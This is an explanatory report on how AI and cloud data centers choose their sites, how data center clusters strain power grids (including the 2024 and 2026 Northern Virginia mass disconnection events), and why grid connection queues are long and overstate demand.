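Delay between a company's own buildings can be a tighter limit on where it builds. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell computing in "regions", each made up of several separate data centers, so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop the service. This only works if the buildings hold the same data at every moment. A bank's software, for example, may write a payment to two buildings and confirm it only once both copies exist. The second copy adds at least 0.5 milliseconds if the buildings are 50 km apart, and at least 20 if they are 2,000 km apart. For a program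 that makes 200 such writes one after another, the delay adds up to a tenth of a second at 50 km and four seconds at 2,000 km. Cloud companies therefore usually keep a region's buildings within about 100 km of each other, and build more in the same area when customers there want more capacity.

Land and taxes narrow the choice further. A large campus needs a big, flat plot where the local authority allows industrial buildings, and a county that has approved one campus often has rules in place for the next. Tax relief can be worth a lot because the equipment is expensive. The IEA puts the planned investment in some of the largest sites under construction at $20–50 billion each. If a developer spends $20 billion on equipment, an exemption from a 5% sales tax saves it $1 billion, and it saves more each time it replaces the servers. Virginia and many other US states offer such exemptions. Efforts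 to attract data centers can also bring in too much demand. After the government of Alberta, in Canada, set out to attract them, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand.

Developers also look for substations with spare capacity. A substation contains transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level that customers can use. A data center next to a substation with spare capacity needs only a short line, while a data center 50 km away may have to wait for the grid company to build a long line. Several developers tend to notice the same spare capacity, and they can use it up quickly. If the utility then builds a larger substation for the area, more data centers are built there.

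### Which reasons matter less for AI

AI models can be trained far from a city because no user is waiting for an answer during a training run. The chips exchange results constantly, so they have to be close together on one campus, but the campus itself can be hundreds of kilometers from an exchange point if it has enough fiber to bring in the training data and send out the finished model. Land, tax relief and an early supply of power therefore matter more to the operator than being near a city.

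Running a finished model falls in between. A chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer, so another 20 milliseconds of delay makes little difference. However, companies often want to use AI on data they already keep in a cloud region, and moving large amounts of data in and out takes time and money. A developer that doesn't yet know whether a site will mostly train or run models therefore has some reason to build near a cloud region. Cities also have the construction workers, roads and strong substations that a large project needs.

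AI developers could build much further from cities than cloud companies can, but so far they mostly have not. For its April 2026 report, the IEA mapped 21 large AI sites in the United States with planned capacities from 600 MW to 5 GW. Of these, 19 were within 65 km of the center of a city with at least 100,000 people.

That test is loose, because a circle with a radius of 65 km covers more than 13,000 square kilometers and the United States has over 300 cities of at least 100,000 people. A site can pass it and still be in open farmland far from any established data center hub. The result does rule out a general move to remote deserts and plains. The new sites are also large relative to the places beside them. The IEA estimates that the smallest of the 21 will use as much electricity as 600,000 households, while a city of 100,000 people has perhaps 40,000 households.

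### What the IEA's mapping shows

The IEA used satellite tracking to measure the finished floor space at the 21 US sites and estimated the installed capacity from that. Capacity had tripled in 18 months and passed 6 GW. Each site will have at least 600 MW, so the 21 will total at least 12.6 GW when complete, which means developers had built at most about half of the planned capacity. Floor space is an indirect measure, because a finished hall may not have its servers yet. By November 2026 the agency was tracking the 93 AI factories worldwide that Morales reports, with around 50 GW of projected capacity, roughly Great Britain's peak demand.

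A separate analysis in the April report covers data centers of all kinds. The IEA took projects from commercial databases, left out those that had not reached a credible stage, and defined a cluster as a group of facilities with a combined designed capacity of at least 500 MW. It found the groups with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that links nearby points, using a radius of 100 km. The algorithm also links each neighbor's neighbors, so a cluster can be longer than the radius. For example, three 200 MW sites in a row, each 80 km from the next, would form one cluster 160 km long.

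About 60% of today's capacity is in clusters. The share rises to more than 65% once developers finish the sites now under construction, and to more than 70% if they also build everything they have announced. Some of this growth is outside the existing clusters, which have around 65% of the capacity under construction but only about 55% of the capacity that developers have announced and not yet started.

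New sites are therefore spreading to more places, but they tend to form new clusters there. This is partly due to how a cluster is defined. Two neighboring 300 MW campuses with nothing else for hundreds of kilometers would count as a new cluster, while a decade ago it would have taken many more buildings to reach 500 MW. The local grid has to deliver 600 MW whether or not the two campuses count as a cluster.

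In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all future data center capacity will be added to existing clusters. In Texas, where data center requests to ERCOT total 160 GW, most future capacity will form new clusters, many of them near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin and some further out, close to energy resources. Europe's planned capacity is the most spread out, but more than half of the continent's capacity will still be in clusters, including the old hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The Middle East and Africa have little clustering so far.

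Governments and security planners may push some data centers away from existing clusters. Countries with 60% of the world's people have only 9% of data center capacity, and some of them now offer tax incentives or require companies to store certain data within their borders. The IEA also notes that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East made physical attack a key risk for data centers. Companies worried about attack have a reason to spread their sites across different places.

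### Data centers' share in Ireland and Virginia

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Most of them are around Dublin, so their share of electricity use there is even higher.

The most recent figures for Virginia come from Dominion and measure power rather than yearly consumption. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents them alongside material from PJM. Data centers account for 27% of the previous record demand in Dominion's zone, which includes a corner of North Carolina and excludes much of western Virginia. Their share of yearly consumption is probably higher, because servers keep running at night when other customers use less.

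Near Washington, data centers in the zone's Loudoun area have drawn up to 4,248 MW, and those in its Prince William area up to 2,186 MW. The two maximums may have occurred at different times, but their sum is about a quarter of the zone's record demand of 25,192 MW, set on 3 July 2026. Dominion also says the two areas process 70% of the world's internet traffic, a common claim, but it gives no measurement to support this.

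The share is likely to keep rising. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that data centers could use up to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. That figure is the top of a range, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

### How a cluster strains a grid with enough generation

A region can have plenty of power stations and still be unable to supply a new data center, because the lines and substations that deliver the power have limited capacity. Current heats a line, making the metal expand and sag. If the line sags too far, electricity can jump to a tree or the ground. Too much current also overheats transformers, which damages their insulation. On a long, heavily loaded line, voltage may fall too low before the metal gets too hot.

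Planners cannot use the grid's full capacity even when all the equipment is working. They generally follow the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, meaning *N* elements with one missing. The spare capacity has to be available before a failure, because protective equipment disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second and the power shifts to the remaining lines before anyone can intervene.

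In a hypothetical area, the only customers are three 300 MW data centers. Two identical lines supply them and share the load equally, and each line can carry 600 MW.

| Sites running at full power | Total demand | Load on each line when both work | Load on the other line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 300 MW | 150 MW (25%) | 300 MW (50%) |
| Two | 600 MW | 300 MW (50%) | 600 MW (100%) |
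| Three | 900 MW | 450 MW (75%) | 900 MW (150%) |

With the third site added, the sites draw 900 MW from two lines that can carry 1,200 MW between them, so each line normally runs at 75% of its limit. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 900 MW, which is 50% more than its limit. Either it overheats or protective equipment disconnects it, and all three sites lose power. The area can therefore safely take only 600 MW, enough for two sites.

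Many lines can briefly carry somewhat more than their normal limit, which gives operators time to react. If the surviving line could take 700 MW for 15 minutes, the area would still have 200 MW too much demand. Even 2,000 MW of idle generation elsewhere in the region would not help, because its power would have to come through the same two lines.

A third line of the same size would solve the problem. With one of the three out of service, the other two could carry 1,200 MW, double what the area can safely draw now. That would also leave room for a fourth site, but the developers would have to wait for the grid company to build the line. Alternatively, one of the sites could agree to cut its draw as soon as a line fails.

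If the developers had chosen three different substations, each with 300 MW of safe spare capacity, none would have needed a new line. Total demand and generation would have been the same, so the shortage in this case comes entirely from where the developers decided to build.

Real clusters are more complicated because homes and businesses use the same lines. If a town in the invented area drew 100 MW, even two data centers would be too many. The three sites also might never all run at full power together. If their combined draw stayed at or below 600 MW, they would meet the rule, but a planner can rely on that only if something stops them from drawing more.

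### The July 2024 event in Northern Virginia

Planners apply the single-failure rule to the grid's own equipment. In a cluster, one ordinary failure can also cause dozens of customers to disconnect from the grid at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, investigated such a case in its *Incident Review*.

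At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, as it normally does because many faults clear on their own, but this fault was permanent. The equipment at each end of the line tried three times, resulting in six short circuits in 82 seconds. It ended each one within 66 milliseconds, as it should have, but voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults.

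Around 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. The utility had not disconnected any of them. Servers and cooling equipment are sensitive to low voltage, so data centers have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly, and diesel generators for longer interruptions. Most battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but many sites also have controls that count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, these controls typically move the site to backup power and keep it there until someone switches it back by hand.

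The first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to this combination of repeated attempts to restore the line and controls that count disturbances, both of which worked as their owners had designed them to.

No single site was large enough to cause the problem. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 points where data centers lost load, supplied by 25 to 30 substations. The losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW and averaged about 25 MW. The data centers behaved like one very large customer because they had similar equipment and were all close enough to the fault to experience the same voltage dips.

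When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce more than customers use, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing and equipment that supports the voltage under heavy load, such as capacitor banks, is still switched on. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and the voltage at 7% above normal. Operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. NERC concluded that neither had reached a dangerous level, but warned that the grid's planners had prepared to suddenly lose large power stations, but not this much demand.

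### Larger losses since 2024

In another such incident, on 17 February 2025, about 40 data centers switched to backup power after a high-voltage line malfunctioned, Blunt and Hiller report. PJM puts the drop in grid demand at about 1.5 GW, while NERC's chief engineer gave 1.8 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. a wire pulled free from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Protective equipment again cleared the fault properly. Data centers in the Loudoun and Prince William areas then dropped 2,970 MW of load. The resulting rise in voltage caused other sites to disconnect, which removed another 1,099 MW. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced.

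That was just under 4% of demand across PJM's territory, but 22% in Dominion's zone. The frequency rose to only 60.092 hertz because the eastern North American grid is so large, and PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The second wave of disconnections is more worrying than the rise in frequency. In July 2024 operators only had to correct the high voltage that followed the loss of load, but in 2026 the high voltage led additional customers to disconnect. Wharton includes Dominion's finding that customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, much sooner than in 2024. These findings are preliminary.

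PJM's engineers believe the data centers disconnect too early. The grid had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics used to switch off during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines on their settings in 2019. This suggests different settings could fix much of the problem. But a data center's owner has little reason to accept any risk to its servers to help the grid, and switching to backup power costs it very little.

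### What grid companies and data centers have to do

In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies recommendations on connecting large loads. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate processes, according to *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a more serious alert that NERC issued on 4 May 2026. In an earlier version of the alert, NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the load losses that occurred.

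The May alert sets out seven "essential actions". Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that one is to test a data center's equipment when it first connects and check that it matches the computer model used in planning. Another is to obtain each site's protection settings and find ways to keep ordinary faults from causing large losses of demand.

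Sources differ on how binding the seven actions are. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that grid companies must implement them, and NERC gave the companies until August to respond. The law firm's other note, Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Signals Growing Reliability Focus on Data Centers* (2026), advises that the alert does not itself create new mandatory obligations. The alert applies to grid companies, and as of August 2026, data centers themselves were not subject to NERC's standards.

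On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which it oversees, to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. According to PJM, these will not yet include a minimum "ride-through" requirement, which sets how large a disturbance in voltage or frequency a site must tolerate without leaving the grid. NERC expects to add one in 2027. A working group published a draft of the technical minimum on 30 July.

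NERC's draft rules would require the owner of a data center to register if the site has at least 50 MW and connects at 100 kilovolts or more. That would cover the large new AI campuses but might miss part of an older cluster like Northern Virginia's, where the average loss at each point in July 2024 was half the 50 MW threshold. The draft allows several buildings to count as one site, so coverage will depend on how NERC draws the boundary around a campus.

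## How a connection queue works and how long it takes

The steps of a grid connection have different names in different countries, but their order is much the same: a request, a study, an offer, a payment, grid reinforcement and tests. In a hypothetical example, a developer applies in January 2027 to connect a 300 MW campus.

### From request to offer

The developer sends its request to the company that owns the local lines, naming the site, the capacity, the date it wants power and how fast demand will grow as the buildings open. The developer usually pays a fee and shows that it controls the land. The company's staff check that the request is complete and give the project a place in the queue. This takes weeks if the papers are in order, and longer if the developer has not chosen its equipment, because engineers need to know how the power supplies and cooling will behave. A big change later,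 say from 300 to 500 MW, often counts as a new request, and the project then loses its place.

The next step is the grid study, which the system operator usually carries out, often with the company that owns the lines. According to the IEA, the study is meant to make sure the grid can absorb the project securely and to identify the upgrades that would require. Engineers start from a computer model of the grid as they expect it to be when the campus opens, including the projects ahead of it in the queue. They add the campus's 300 MW and check that the grid still meets the N-1 rule, that voltage stays within limits, and that circuit breakers could interrupt the current in a short circuit. Since the mass disconnections in Virginia, they also have good reason to simulate the whole campus suddenly disconnecting from the grid. If something overloads, they look for an upgrade that fixes it and run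 the model again.

The study determines how much power the site can have, from when, and what the grid company has to build first. Many projects stall at this stage. In many jurisdictions, grid companies still do the studies one after another, as the consulting firm BCG points out in *The grid can't keep up*. If each study takes six months, the tenth project in line gets its result after five years. The wait gets longer as the queue grows. The Texas queue for large loads more than tripled between December 2024 and January 2026, so a team that completes a fixed number of studies a year would need more than three times as long to clear it.

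The grid company then uses the result to make an offer that states the point of connection, the required reinforcement, the developer's share of the cost and an expected energization date. The developer normally has a few weeks or months to accept. The two sides may disagree about who pays for equipment that later customers will also use, and what happens if the grid company misses the date. The date is usually an estimate because it depends on permits and deliveries that the grid company does not control.

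### From payment to energization

When the developer accepts, it signs a contract and puts down a deposit or a guarantee. Until then the grid company will rarely order a transformer for a single customer, because its other customers might have to pay for it if the project fell through. But banks often want a firm date for power before they lend, so a project can get stuck for months if the developer needs a loan to pay the grid company and the grid company won't set a date until it is paid.

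Reinforcement usually takes longest. The grid company designs the new equipment, obtains permits and land rights, orders parts and builds. Joining a new line to an old one can add delay, because crews usually have to switch the old line off, and the system operator allows that only when the remaining lines can carry the load. On many grids that means spring or autumn. If a part arrives a month late and the crew misses its slot, the next slot may be half a year away.

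Engineers test the protection equipment, meters and communication links before they energize the substation, and then the buildings one at a time. This work normally takes weeks or a few months, though a failed test can add more time. The checks NERC asked for in May 2026 will make it more thorough.

### How one withdrawal changes other projects' results

Each study assumes that the projects earlier in the queue will be built. If one of them withdraws, the results for the projects behind it may no longer be valid. Suppose four data centers want to use the same lines, which have 600 MW of spare capacity. A new line would add 1,000 MW and cost $200 million.

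| Project, in queue order | Request | Original result | Result after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | Fits (300 MW in total) | Withdrawn |
| B | 200 MW | Fits (500 MW) | Fits (200 MW) |
| C | 300 MW | Needs the new line (800 MW) | Fits (500 MW) |
| D | 400 MW | Fits once C's line is there (1,200 MW) | Needs the new line (900 MW) |

After A withdraws, C no longer has to pay for a line or wait for one. D's developer had planned around C paying for that line, and now has to pay the whole $200 million itself. If D withdraws too, the grid company has to study every project behind D again. Nothing changes for B, but the engineers have to check before they can be sure of that.

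Grid companies can avoid much of this by studying projects in groups. If the four projects share the line's cost in proportion to their size, each pays about $167,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for A. When A leaves, the other three still need the line, so their price rises to about $222,000 per megawatt. D's bill goes from $67 million to $89 million, a much smaller shock than a bill for $200 million. A large enough rise can still make a second project withdraw, and then the remaining two pay more again.

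Group studies also shorten the wait for later projects and lengthen it for earlier ones. If the grid company studies ten projects together in 18 months, instead of one after another at six months each, the tenth gets its answer three and a half years sooner and the first gets its answer a year later. ERCOT has moved to group studies, starting with a group it calls Batch Zero. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, finds no evidence so far that the move has helped.

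### How queues for power plants differ

Most of the published research on connection queues concerns power plants, and only part of it applies to data centers. Before connecting a power plant, engineers check whether the lines can carry its output away. For a data center, they check whether the lines can deliver the power it needs and whether the region has enough generation at peak demand. If a line is full, the system operator can tell a wind farm to produce less for an hour. Data centers have traditionally expected full supply at all times, so the grid company has to complete more of the grid reinforcement before connecting them.

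Power plants and data centers also follow different rules. In the United States, FERC sets standard procedures for connecting power plants to the high-voltage grid, and in Order 2023 it told grid companies to study the plants in groups. Data centers have mostly applied to their local utility under state rules or the utility's own, and the utility did not always publish a list of requests. FERC has since opened a proceeding on large loads (RM26-4). *Project Stalled*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, warns that both reforms take years to have an effect.

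According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in the solar publication PV Tech, almost 80% of the US power plants proposed between 2000 and 2018 withdrew before connection, and the time projects spend in the queue has risen by 70% over a decade. Withdrawals probably contribute to the longer waits, since each one can lead to more studies.

The laboratory also found, according to BCG, that plants built between 2000 and 2007 took less than two years to go from connection request to commercial operation, while the median for plants built in 2023 was five years. This measure has a clear start and end, but it includes construction time and leaves out the large majority of projects, which never reached operation. Waits for data centers are rarely defined this clearly.

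The two queues can also delay each other. A data center that needs more generation in its region depends on power plants that are still waiting to connect. The IEA notes that both kinds of request put pressure on the same regulatory system, so a rush of battery projects can slow a largely unrelated data center's study.

### Current waits

The wait for a connection is as long as five to ten years in many jurisdictions, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. Kitson's account of the November Outlook describes strain on grids and equipment supply chains but gives no length for the queues.

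Figures for single countries come from varied sources. Energy Central's *Data centers could tally $1T in new builds by 2030*, a short item on a power-industry website, cites an average from JLL. *Powering Data Centers* (2025), by the consulting firm Deloitte and the law firm Orrick, mentions the longest waits. BCG has collected statements from a regulator, a trade body and a news site.

| Market | Wait | Kind of figure | When the clock starts | Source |
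|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 years | Average | Not stated | JLL, in Energy Central |
| United States | 7 years | Maximum, for "some requests" | Not stated | Deloitte |
| Great Britain | More than 5 years of delay | Average, all kinds of project | Probably the date the developer asked for | Ofgem, the energy regulator (2023), in BCG |
| Great Britain | More than 10 years | Maximum, in some regions | Not stated | Orrick |
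| Netherlands | Up to 10 years | Maximum, data centers | Not stated | PPC Land (2025), in BCG |
| Germany | Up to 7 years | "Average of up to" | Not stated | German Data Center Association (2025), in BCG |

The two US figures are compatible because one is an average and the other is a maximum. If nine projects wait three years and a tenth project waits ten, the average is 3.7 years. Newspapers tend to print the maximum, but a developer choosing a site would learn more from the average, especially the average for the substation it is considering. The German figure mixes an average with a maximum, and may mean that the average wait reaches seven years in the worst region.

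The date from which the wait is counted matters almost as much. Suppose a developer first talks to the grid company in January 2024, files a complete request a year later, signs a contract in January 2027 and gets power in January 2031. The wait is seven, six or four years, depending on the starting date. Ofgem's figure measures delay, which normally means the time between the date a developer wanted and the date it was offered, so a project with a five-year delay may wait seven or eight years in all. Ofgem's average is also three years old and includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, which made up most of the British queue.

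When a queue is growing fast, the average wait for finished projects will be too low a guide for new ones. It includes projects that applied years ago, when fewer others were waiting, and leaves out those still in the queue. The US average of four years may therefore understate the wait for a developer applying today.

In Northern Virginia, Dominion told developers in 2024 that a site of more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years, the same maximum Deloitte gives for the country. Some sites with existing contracts and room at a nearby substation will get power much sooner. In Texas, the wait for new projects now depends largely on how quickly ERCOT completes its group studies and how much reinforcement the grid turns out to need, so earlier waits are a poor guide.

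In 2022 EirGrid, the Irish system operator, did not expect to offer new connections to data centers around Dublin before 2028. A developer that wanted to apply there in 2022 therefore faced a six-year wait for an offer, with construction still to follow. Ireland has since adopted national rules that require data centers to bring new generation onto the grid and to match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. BloombergNEF expects the rules to stimulate investment in gas plants, so the wait for an Irish data center may now depend on how soon its developer can get a gas turbine.

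The IEA reports that Singapore paused new data center projects in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 MW in total, little more than half of what the average British project alone would need. Applicants have to meet national strategic objectives, according to BloombergNEF. A developer that fails to win a share can't get a connection by waiting, so an estimated wait in years would mean little. The grid may not be the main obstacle elsewhere in Asia. BloombergNEF, whose study also covers India, Indonesia and Malaysia, says some emerging markets offer fairly quick grid access but depend heavily on coal.

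The Dutch wait is the longest in the survey that BCG quotes, but Orrick reports waits of more than ten years in parts of Britain. Both figures are secondhand maximums, so they do not show which country is slower.

### Why the data center is finished first

O'Sullivan gives two to three years as the time to build a data center, roughly twice that for a high-voltage line or a new substation, and 10 to 15 years for plans to expand a grid. The article does not make clear which of these times come from the IEA, but they are consistent with what others in the industry describe. *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power*, from EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund, refers to the same mismatch between data center and grid timelines. Data Center Frontier writes that within three years connection queues became the main reason otherwise viable AI campuses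 miss their opening dates.

A data center is quick to build because its developer controls most of the work. The developer owns the land, needs permission from one local authority and can build several identical halls at once. A 60 km power line may cross hundreds of properties and several districts, and it cannot carry power if even 1 km is missing.

For the invented campus, assume the grid company has to build a new line as well as install a transformer. The study takes a year, and the offer and payment take six months. Getting permission for the line takes three years, and building it takes two. The transformer takes two and a half years to arrive and six months to install, so it is in place before the line is finished. Tests take three months. The developer starts building the campus when it signs the contract and finishes in two and a half years.

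| Date | At the data center | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Developer applies | Study begins |
| January 2028 | Design work | Study ends, offer follows |
| July 2028 | Construction begins | Contract signed, transformer ordered, permit process begins |
| January 2031 | Halls ready | Transformer arrives, no permission yet for the line |
| July 2031 | Halls waiting | Transformer installed, construction of the line begins |
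| July 2033 | Halls waiting | Line finished, tests begin |
| October 2033 | First servers switched on | Energization |

The campus gets power six years and nine months after the request, within the IEA's range of five to ten years. Its halls are ready for the last two years and nine months of that wait.

Leaving a finished data center empty while it waits for a connection is expensive. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including the computers, or $12–15 billion for 300 MW. A sensible developer would delay buying the chips, since they would otherwise be nearly three years old before they were used. But if the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment make up a quarter of the lower figure, the developer still has $3 billion tied up. At an annual financing cost of 8%, the wait costs about $660 million.

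The developer could instead start construction in early 2031 and finish when the line is ready. That saves the financing cost, but the developer has to trust the grid company's date. If permission for the line came through a year early, the line would be ready before the halls. Many developers would probably rather finish the building too early than too late, particularly while customers are competing for computing capacity.

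The grid company could also start sooner by planning the line before anyone has signed a contract, on the expectation that data centers will come. Households and businesses would then risk paying for a line that nobody needs, because an unknown share of the projects in the queue will never be built. The problem is worse for the largest grid expansions. A plan that takes 10 to 15 years and begins in January 2027 would deliver power between 2037 and 2042. By then, the developer of a campus that opened in 2029 could be on its second or third set of servers.

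### Delivery times for equipment

The IEA puts the average delivery time for transformers at two to three years. O'Sullivan reports two to four years, and up to five for the highest class, compared with 6 to 12 months in the past. That would be a fourfold increase. An IEA survey of manufacturers and grid companies from early 2025 found a smaller increase, with average times for large transformers and cables almost doubling since 2021. The survey is the better evidence, and a doubling to two or three years would put the 2021 average at 12 to 18 months.

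Large transformers are slow to make because they are usually built to order. Workers wind the copper coils partly by hand, dry the insulation for days and test the finished unit at high voltage. A unit can weigh hundreds of tons, so it travels to the site on a special truck or rail car. Only a limited number of factories can make these transformers, which require special steel and skilled staff. Factory owners won't pay for another production hall unless they believe demand will last.

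Switchgear, the circuit breakers and switches that isolate a line or transformer, can delay a substation just as much. O'Sullivan lists it with transformers and cables among the products whose makers have full order books, and adds that copper is in short supply. A substation needs all of these parts, so it can't be finished until the last one arrives.

Gas turbines take the longest to deliver. The IEA, citing the research firm Wood Mackenzie, puts delivery at around five years, and orders rose by 70% in 2025. This delay limits how far developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power. It also affects data centers that rely entirely on the grid, because a region short of dependable supply may have to add power plants before it can accept more demand.

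Data center chips are also in short supply, but these shortages may end sooner. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. A campus that opens in the 2030s will get most of its servers from factories that have not been built yet, while its power line may depend on a permit application filed in 2028.

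### Paperwork, equipment and planning permission

Faster studies, deliveries and permits do not all help the same projects. The next table halves one delay at a time for the invented campus. The last column is for a similar campus next to a substation whose existing lines have enough capacity, so it needs a new transformer but no new line.

| Change | Energization with a new line | Energization with a transformer only |
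|---|---|---|
| None | October 2033 | October 2031 |
| Study takes 6 months instead of 12 | April 2033 | April 2031 |
| Transformer arrives in 15 months instead of 30 | October 2033 | July 2030 |
| Permission for the line takes 18 months instead of 36 | April 2032 | October 2031 |

Faster transformer deliveries would not connect the campus that needs a line any sooner, because its transformer is installed two years before the line is ready anyway. They would help the other campus more than any other change, since its connection would be ready six months before the halls, with no wait for the grid. Quicker studies would help both campuses, but only by six months.

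Paperwork delays are the cheapest to reduce, because doing so takes staff and rules but no factories. Grid companies can hire engineers, study projects in groups and publish maps of spare capacity so that developers send fewer hopeless requests. The IEA reports that several jurisdictions are setting clearer deadlines for studies, in some cases with penalties for system operators as well as developers. BloombergNEF distinguishes policies that improve the quality of applications, such as entry rules and deposits, from those that speed up the processing of good ones. It concludes that most of these policies are too new for anyone to measure their effect on waiting times.

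Paperwork reforms can also save less time than expected. If a grid company halves the time for all its studies, more projects order transformers in the same year. Unless factories raise their output, deliveries then take longer, which cancels some of the time saved.

The remedies for equipment delays are earlier orders and more factories. A grid company that expects to need twenty transformers over five years can reserve places in a factory's schedule before it knows which substations will get them. This works only if the units are interchangeable, so the company must choose a few standard designs. Reserving twenty places is less risky than ordering one transformer for one uncertain customer, because a unit that one data center no longer needs can go to another or replace an old transformer.

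Planning permission is the hardest of the three to speed up with money. A grid company can pay more for an earlier place in a transformer factory's queue, but it can't pay a court to rule sooner on a landowner's objection. Governments can set deadlines for permits, let one authority decide on the whole route and limit repeated appeals. Each of these measures gives the people who will live beside the line less influence. Routes along existing lines or highways may meet less resistance, although they can be longer.

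The data center also needs its own permission, and opposition to such projects is growing. The IEA reports that 20 US projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. A grid company may already have spent a year studying a project when this happens, and if the project withdraws, the results can change for others in the queue. Some governments try to settle both permission and grid access in advance by choosing the location themselves. BloombergNEF describes special economic zones where projects near spare grid capacity get permits faster.

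## How many queued projects will be built

Developers will probably build less than half of the data center capacity now waiting for a grid connection, at least at the sites and sizes they have requested. Nobody can measure the share directly yet, because most of the requests are too recent. In Britain, the capacity of all customers with a contracted place in the queue rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. At least two-thirds of that capacity had therefore been in the queue for seven months or less, while a connection takes years. The best evidence so far comes from places where developers have had to pay to keep their place in the queue.

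### Why queues overstate demand

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data center and would accept a site in any of four states. It doesn't know which utility can supply power first, so it applies to one in each state. Each utility records a request for 500 MW, and together the requests add up to 2 GW of planned demand. When one utility makes a good offer, the developer withdraws the other three requests. This removes 1.5 GW from the queues, although the developer is still building the one data center it planned.

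A planner who knew about this habit could divide every request by four. The regional total would then be right, but each utility would plan for 125 MW, when one will have to supply 500 MW and the other three nothing. A discount can help to forecast how many power stations a region needs, but it is little use for deciding whether to build a particular power line.

Utilities can't easily spot the duplicates, because requests are often confidential and a developer can apply through a different company each time. Developers also reserve more capacity than they need. If the site in the example will never draw more than 400 MW, the four queues overstate its demand by a factor of five.

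Other applicants have no customer for the site and no plan to build on it themselves. Ofgem describes "powered land developers", who secure land, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package to a company that will build. Land becomes much more valuable once it has permission and a connection, so selling one site may pay for a whole portfolio. Unsold projects stay in the queue because keeping a place costs little. Many developers hope to sell or lease to a comparatively small number of companies that need the computing power.

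Between May 2024 and August 2025, the owners of at least 9 GW of planned battery projects in Britain changed their connection requests from batteries to data centers.

The cost of building every project also suggests that much of the queue is unrealistic. Ofgem counts about 315 data center projects totaling 73 GW and estimates that they would cost £693 billion, or 23% of the UK's yearly economic output. That is more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

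### What the British and Texan figures show

The ratio of Britain's data center pipeline to its peak demand is 1.1 using the IET's figures and 1.6 using Ofgem's. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* summarizes a survey by NESO, the British system operator, that matches the IET's figures of 140 schemes and 50 GW. In that survey, 71 data centers totaling about 20 GW had a financial commitment and a final investment decision. They make up 40% of the survey's capacity and 27% of Ofgem's total.

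Even 20 GW may be too high. At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, those 71 projects would cost £190 billion, about 6% of the UK's yearly output. Companies are unlikely to have firmly committed that much money. The survey was voluntary, and developers have a reason to overstate their projects' progress.

Texas now fits the IEA's description much more clearly than Britain does. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects have requested connection to the ERCOT grid, and that 90% of them are data centers. Only 250 to 300 of them qualify for ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero. Those projects, most of them data centers, have requested about 200 GW, more than twice the record peak that the grid set in July 2026.

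Batch Zero and the British data center queue total 273 GW. The IEA reportedly expects developers to complete 120 GW worldwide by 2030. That would be at most 44% of the capacity in these two queues, even if developers built nothing elsewhere.

System operators already discount what developers tell them. Local utilities' reports implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031, but ERCOT cut this to 145 GW in its 2025 long-term forecast, partly by assuming that data centers would draw only about half of the power they had requested. The cut removed more than half of the growth above the record peak at the time, which was about 85 GW.

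Requests then grew faster than the discounts applied to them. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the forecasts implied Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, and that ERCOT itself said they were wrong because of the influx of data centers. PJM corrected its forecast much less. It had expected its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers, and improvements to its method lowered the 2030 figure by less than 1 GW.

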